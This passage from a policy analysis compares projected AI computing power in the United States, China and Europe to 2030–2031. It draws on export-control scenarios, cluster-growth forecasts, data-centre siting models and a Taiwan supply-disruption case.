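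Research speeds up less than in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute would make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root. Parrack puts the advantage between the two countries at ninefold, which would make research about three times as fast if each country pooled its chips. If the leader's research ran at 1.9 times its rival's speed and none of its methods leaked, its lead, which has stayed at a few months, would grow by almost 11 months of the rival's progress every year and could become very large.

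A lead of the same length would also be worth more. If AI doubled the speed of progress in both countries, a seven-month lag would contain as much progress as 14 months do now. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour strict export controls argue that the United States has only a limited time to use its compute advantage before this happens. Others, including Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, expect AI research to speed up gradually and warn that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner.

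Parrack notes that China could erase most or all of the American lead at once by stealing a model's weights, and that American developers are not on course to protect them against a foreign government. Distillation would erode the lead more slowly, but it would also let Chinese developers benefit from research they lacked the compute to do. Parrack therefore argues that the United States has room to slow its research and use the time to improve security.

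A slowdown would still leave the United States with more compute than China for putting AI to work. Parrack calculates that if China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other work as China. This assumes a single American research programme. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15.

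In their post, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. The answer depends on why Chinese models have kept up. If Chinese developers rely mostly on distilling American models, they would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. If their progress comes mainly from Chinese research and chips, they would keep going and could catch up within a few months, which is how far they now trail.

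## Projecting the gap to 2030

In mid-2026 the United States hosted about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Forecasts of that ratio for 2030 range from 3 to 17, mainly because nobody knows how strictly the American government will control access to American chips or how many chips China will make.

### From yearly additions to a future fleet

Forecasters start from the current stock and repeat the same sum for each year:

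next year's fleet = this year's fleet – retired chips + (world production × the country's share of deliveries)

Each term needs its own assumption. World production depends on factories and memory suppliers, while a country's share of deliveries depends on money, customers and export rules. An electricity shortage can delay the use of delivered chips or divert them to another country.

A country's share can fall even while its fleet doubles, as in this invented example:

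| H100e | One country | World |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 2 million | 20 million |
| Added during the year | 2.2 million | 31 million |
| Retired during the year | 0.2 million | 1 million |
| Stock at the end | 4 million | 50 million |
| Country's share | 10% at the start, 8% at the end | |

The country has twice as much computing power as before, but its share of the world total has fallen because that total is 2.5 times as large.

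Retirements would matter much more if growth slowed. If chips last four years and the total computing power ever delivered grows 2.5-fold a year, less than 3% of it is old enough to retire. At 1.25-fold a year, the share would be about 40%. If a country lost access to new chips, its fleet would shrink as old chips retired.

### Scoring a forecast from 2025

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends for leading clusters to 2030. They forecast a cluster of 500,000 H100e in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027, measured at 16-bit precision. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e in June 2026, more than twice the forecast for that month and above the forecast for June 2027.

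The next table compares Colossus 2 with the forecast trend for November 2026. Colossus 2's H100e figure is the same at 16-bit and 8-bit precision.

| | Forecast, June 2026 | Forecast, June 2027 | Trend, November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Actual ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e (16-bit) | 500,000 | 1 million | 730,000 | 1,475,000 | 2.0 |
| AI chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | 390,000 | 585,000 | 1.5 |
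| Power, with cooling | 600 MW | 1 GW | 800 MW | about 1,740 MW | 2.2 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | $17 billion | about $33 billion | 1.9 |

The hardware cost of Colossus 2 assumes that computers account for 70% of the site's $47 billion.

Most of the error came from a starting point that was too low. The forecast figures match a record of 200,000 H100e in June 2025 growing 2.5-fold a year, but Amazon's New Carlisle campus already had 300,000 H100e that month, by Epoch AI's later estimate. Starting from 300,000 would have given 1.1 million H100e for November 2026, a quarter below the actual figure. The rest came from growth, which was about threefold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

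Colossus 2 was not a lone exception. The second-largest site, OpenAI's in Abilene, was also about 40% above the trend.

Pilz and colleagues' forecast was too low for 2026 but could still be too high for 2030. Their trend leads to a single site in June 2030 with 2 million chips providing 20 million H100e, at a hardware cost of $200 billion and using 9 GW of power. If Colossus 2 is the starting point, the same growth rates lead to a site that needs about 21 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a 5 GW cluster would use more power than London does on average, and they think sites of 2 to 3 GW could be built within five years.

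Pilz and colleagues expected electrical power to become the main limit. If companies respond by spreading training over several sites, the largest site will be a worse guide to what a country can train. They also predicted that the United States would keep its lead for at least six more years. That prediction has held so far, since the American share of the world's computing power was still rising in the first half of 2026.

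### Two American policies toward China

Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled two directions for American policy in December 2026. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the hyperscalers. In the strict scenario, the government enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The ratios compare the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies:

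| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027, strict enforcement doubles the gap, from 6 times the Chinese total to 12 times. By 2030, Chinese production matters as much as American policy. If the American total is 100 units in every case, Chinese companies have about 6 units under strict enforcement with slow production growth. Fast production growth adds about 14 units, and so does access to foreign chips. With both, Chinese companies have 33 units.

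Fast growth in Chinese chip production therefore reduces the ratio much more under strict enforcement, when Chinese companies have few other sources of chips. That growth is also very hard to predict, because Huawei's output depends heavily on how quickly Chinese memory makers expand.

Rhodium Group's ratio compares the compute hosted in the United States with the compute used by China, so a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents could count on both sides. This double counting changes the ratio only slightly, but access to rented chips is less secure than access to owned ones. If a third of China's computing power in the 5-times case came from American hyperscalers and the US government cut it off, the ratio would rise to 7.5.

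A single year of policy can have a large effect because each year's additions are large compared with the existing stock. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (October 2025), Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if the US government banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. They estimated that it would gain less than 4 times as much if the government allowed sales of the B30A, a smaller version of Nvidia's B300.

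These ratios compare only additions, not total stocks. At the end of 2025, the United States hosted roughly 15 million H100e, while Chinese companies owned 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. If the United States added 29 million in 2026, the ratio between the two stocks would rise from 8 to about 15 under the ban, or fall to less than 5 with B30A sales.

The new limits on remote access have moved policy toward strict enforcement. But Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios is most likely, because American officials fear Chinese retaliation and technology executives gain and lose influence over the president. Jensen Huang's position shows how fast that influence can change. He resigned as head of Nvidia in November, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, describe him as back in charge by 4 December. They still expect controls to tighten, with more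 legislation on the way.

Rhodium Group criticizes both American camps for giving too little weight to the drawbacks of their own policies. Its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and that Western countries must pool their demand and production. The firm also believes that any coherent policy, including a transactional one, requires ending smuggling and unregulated remote access.

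### Europe's share in gigawatts

Europe 2031 forecasts power capacity instead of chip speed, and projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW by 2031. Annual growth in the forecast slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because chipmakers will not have enough extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Europe 2031 checks the total against an estimate that about 700 such machines will exist by 2031. If half of their output went to AI chips, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031.

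The forecasters estimated each region's share differently. For Europe, they added up existing and announced data centres. They took China's current share from Epoch AI's data on chip owners and its future share from forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They assigned the remainder to the United States, so any error in the other shares also changes the American one.

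| Region | Share of world capacity in 2031 (GW) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 255 GW |
| China | about 15% | about 56 GW |
| Europe, including Britain and Norway | just over 5% | about 21 GW |
| Other countries | about 11% | about 41 GW |

Europe's share is about 5% now and would be about the same in 2031, although its capacity would grow roughly tenfold. The EU's share would be smaller, since Norway alone accounts for 9% of European capacity. France would have 37% of that capacity.

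The forecast also shows Europe's share rising briefly to 8% in 2028, which looks optimistic. World capacity should be over 100 GW by then, so Europe would need at least 8 GW, four times the capacity the project lists for the end of 2026. Many announced sites would have to open on time to reach that. The gigafactories would help little. Even if all seven had 1.5 million H100e between them, they would provide only about 1% of the world total at the end of 2027, assuming additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

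Measuring in gigawatts makes China look stronger, because its chips do less arithmetic per watt. Europe 2031 acknowledges that China's current share is 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. If Chinese chips stay as far behind in efficiency, 15% of the world's gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7% of its H100e. The United States would then have 4.6 times as much capacity as China in gigawatts and about 11 times as much in H100e. Both ratios come from the same forecast, but the first is close to the ratio in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario and the second to the ratio in its strict one.

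Running the American fleet's 255 GW all year would take about 2,200 terawatt-hours of electricity, half of what the United States generated in 2023. China's 56 GW would take about 5% of Chinese generation. If the American grid cannot grow fast enough to supply this, companies will have to generate far more power on site or build data centers in other countries.

Europe 2031 calls for more ambition from European governments. In its alternative ending, Europe reaches 15% of world capacity by 2031, mostly at the expense of the United States, whose share falls by 9 percentage points. China's share falls by only 1.5 points, so the ratio of US to Chinese capacity falls only slightly, from 4.6 to about 4.4. The forecasters assume that hosting more chips in Europe would not increase world production, because suppliers are already making almost as many as they can.

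### Where companies would build

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used a financial model to compare ten countries, not including China. The model adds up revenue and costs over 12 years for a site with Nvidia GB200 chips, discounts later income by about 6% a year, and includes the site's value at the end. The researchers assume the same revenue in every country, starting at $10 per chip-hour with the chips in use 70% of the time.

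The estimate is the average of two cases. In one, the owner runs gas turbines on site until the grid connection is ready. In the other, the owner waits for the grid. For the United States, the two cases take 18 and 30 months, so the average is 24.

The ranking depends heavily on how fast each country builds. The United States would overtake the United Arab Emirates for first place if it built nine months faster, and India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. For example, their estimate of how long a grid connection takes in India relies mainly on two projects by one company.

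The model shows where a site would earn more, but it cannot predict how many chips each country will get. If companies always chose the most profitable location, they would build everything in the Emirates, yet most new computing power goes to the United States. Customers, security or access to chips can easily outweigh the Emirates' small advantage in the model. Forecasters can still use the model to judge where American companies might go if delays at home get worse. Finland, Canada and India are plausible candidates.

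The paper aims to persuade democracies to form a coalition that keeps AI development out of authoritarian hands. Alasdair Phillips-Robins also advised the US Commerce Secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the Commerce Department was expanding its chip controls. The researchers want democracies to gain ground on their rivals and say they do not want construction to speed up overall. Their emphasis on permits and grid connections fits that aim, but readers can inspect the calculations behind it, and the researchers offer the model to anyone who asks.

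### A disruption in Taiwan

The growth in all these forecasts depends on Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. A war or blockade could stop most deliveries to the United States and Europe at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as that of the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled a Taiwan shock among other cases. Insurance Journal (2026) reports an estimate that a war over Taiwan would reduce GDP in the first year by 11% in China, 10.9% in the EU and 6.6% in the United States. These figures cover the phones, computers and cars that need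 Taiwanese chips, so they are a poor guide to the effect on AI fleets.

The effect on AI chips could be the reverse. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that everyone would lose access to Taiwanese production, while China's own factories would probably suffer less. It adds that China probably would not gain much by capturing Taiwan's factories, because much of chipmaker TSMC's advantage is its engineers' knowledge.

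Suppose the United States received no new chips for two years after mid-2026, while Chinese companies kept making 1.1 million H100e a year, as they are expected to in 2026. The American fleet would stay at 20 million H100e, and China's would grow from 2.7 million to 4.9 million. The American fleet would then be about 4 times the size of China's, down from about 7 times.

China would probably do worse than that, because Huawei still depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100e a year. Even if other Chinese designers added nothing, the ratio would fall to between 5 and 6. The United States would keep its lead in installed chips but lose its much larger lead in new ones, and the ratio would keep falling until deliveries resumed.

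### The assumptions that matter most

The size of the world's fleet depends most on continued production in Taiwan. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will be about seven times as large in mid-2028 as in mid-2026. Without Taiwan's production, it would barely grow. None of the sources used here gives a probability for such a disruption, so a forecaster should treat it as a separate scenario instead of averaging it into the main one.

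The ratio between the United States and China depends on other assumptions too. The last column shows how many times larger the higher ratio is than the lower one:

| Assumption | Cases compared | US ÷ China | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip production | Slow or fast growth under strict enforcement, 2030 | 17 or 5 | 3.4 |
| American policy on access | Strict or transactional with slow Chinese growth, 2030 | 17 or 5 | 3.4 |
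| Unit | H100e or gigawatts, 2031 | 11 or 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Smuggled chips in the starting stock | Low or high estimate, end of 2025 | 10 or 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Taiwanese supply | Before or after two years without deliveries, mid-2026 to mid-2028 | 7 or 4 | 1.8 |
| Europe's ambition | Default or alternative ending, 2031 | 4.6 or 4.4 (GW) | 1.05 |

The Taiwan row understates the effect of losing two years of deliveries, because the gap would probably have widened during those years under strict enforcement. Rhodium Group projects a ratio of 12 for 2027, so a ratio of 4 would be a third of that.

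The starting stock may be even less certain than the table suggests. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly 1 to 1.8 million H100e, depending on the chip models and on whether the figure includes cooling. Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 is much lower, at 660,000. Some of the difference could come from chips that arrived in 2026.

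An error in the starting stock matters less each year as the fleet grows. The low and high smuggling estimates differ by 1.3 million H100e, about half of China's fleet in mid-2026. If that fleet grew to 20 million H100e by 2030, the same difference would be about 6% of it. Errors in yearly additions do not shrink like this, so evidence on Chinese memory production and enforcement of the November rule would improve a 2030 forecast more than a better count of today's chips would.

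For the EU, the result depends mostly on whether announced sites open and on where American companies choose to build. If a third of Europe 2031's planned growth never happened, Europe would have about 15 GW in 2031, or 4% of the world total. That would still be more than seven times its capacity at the end of 2026.
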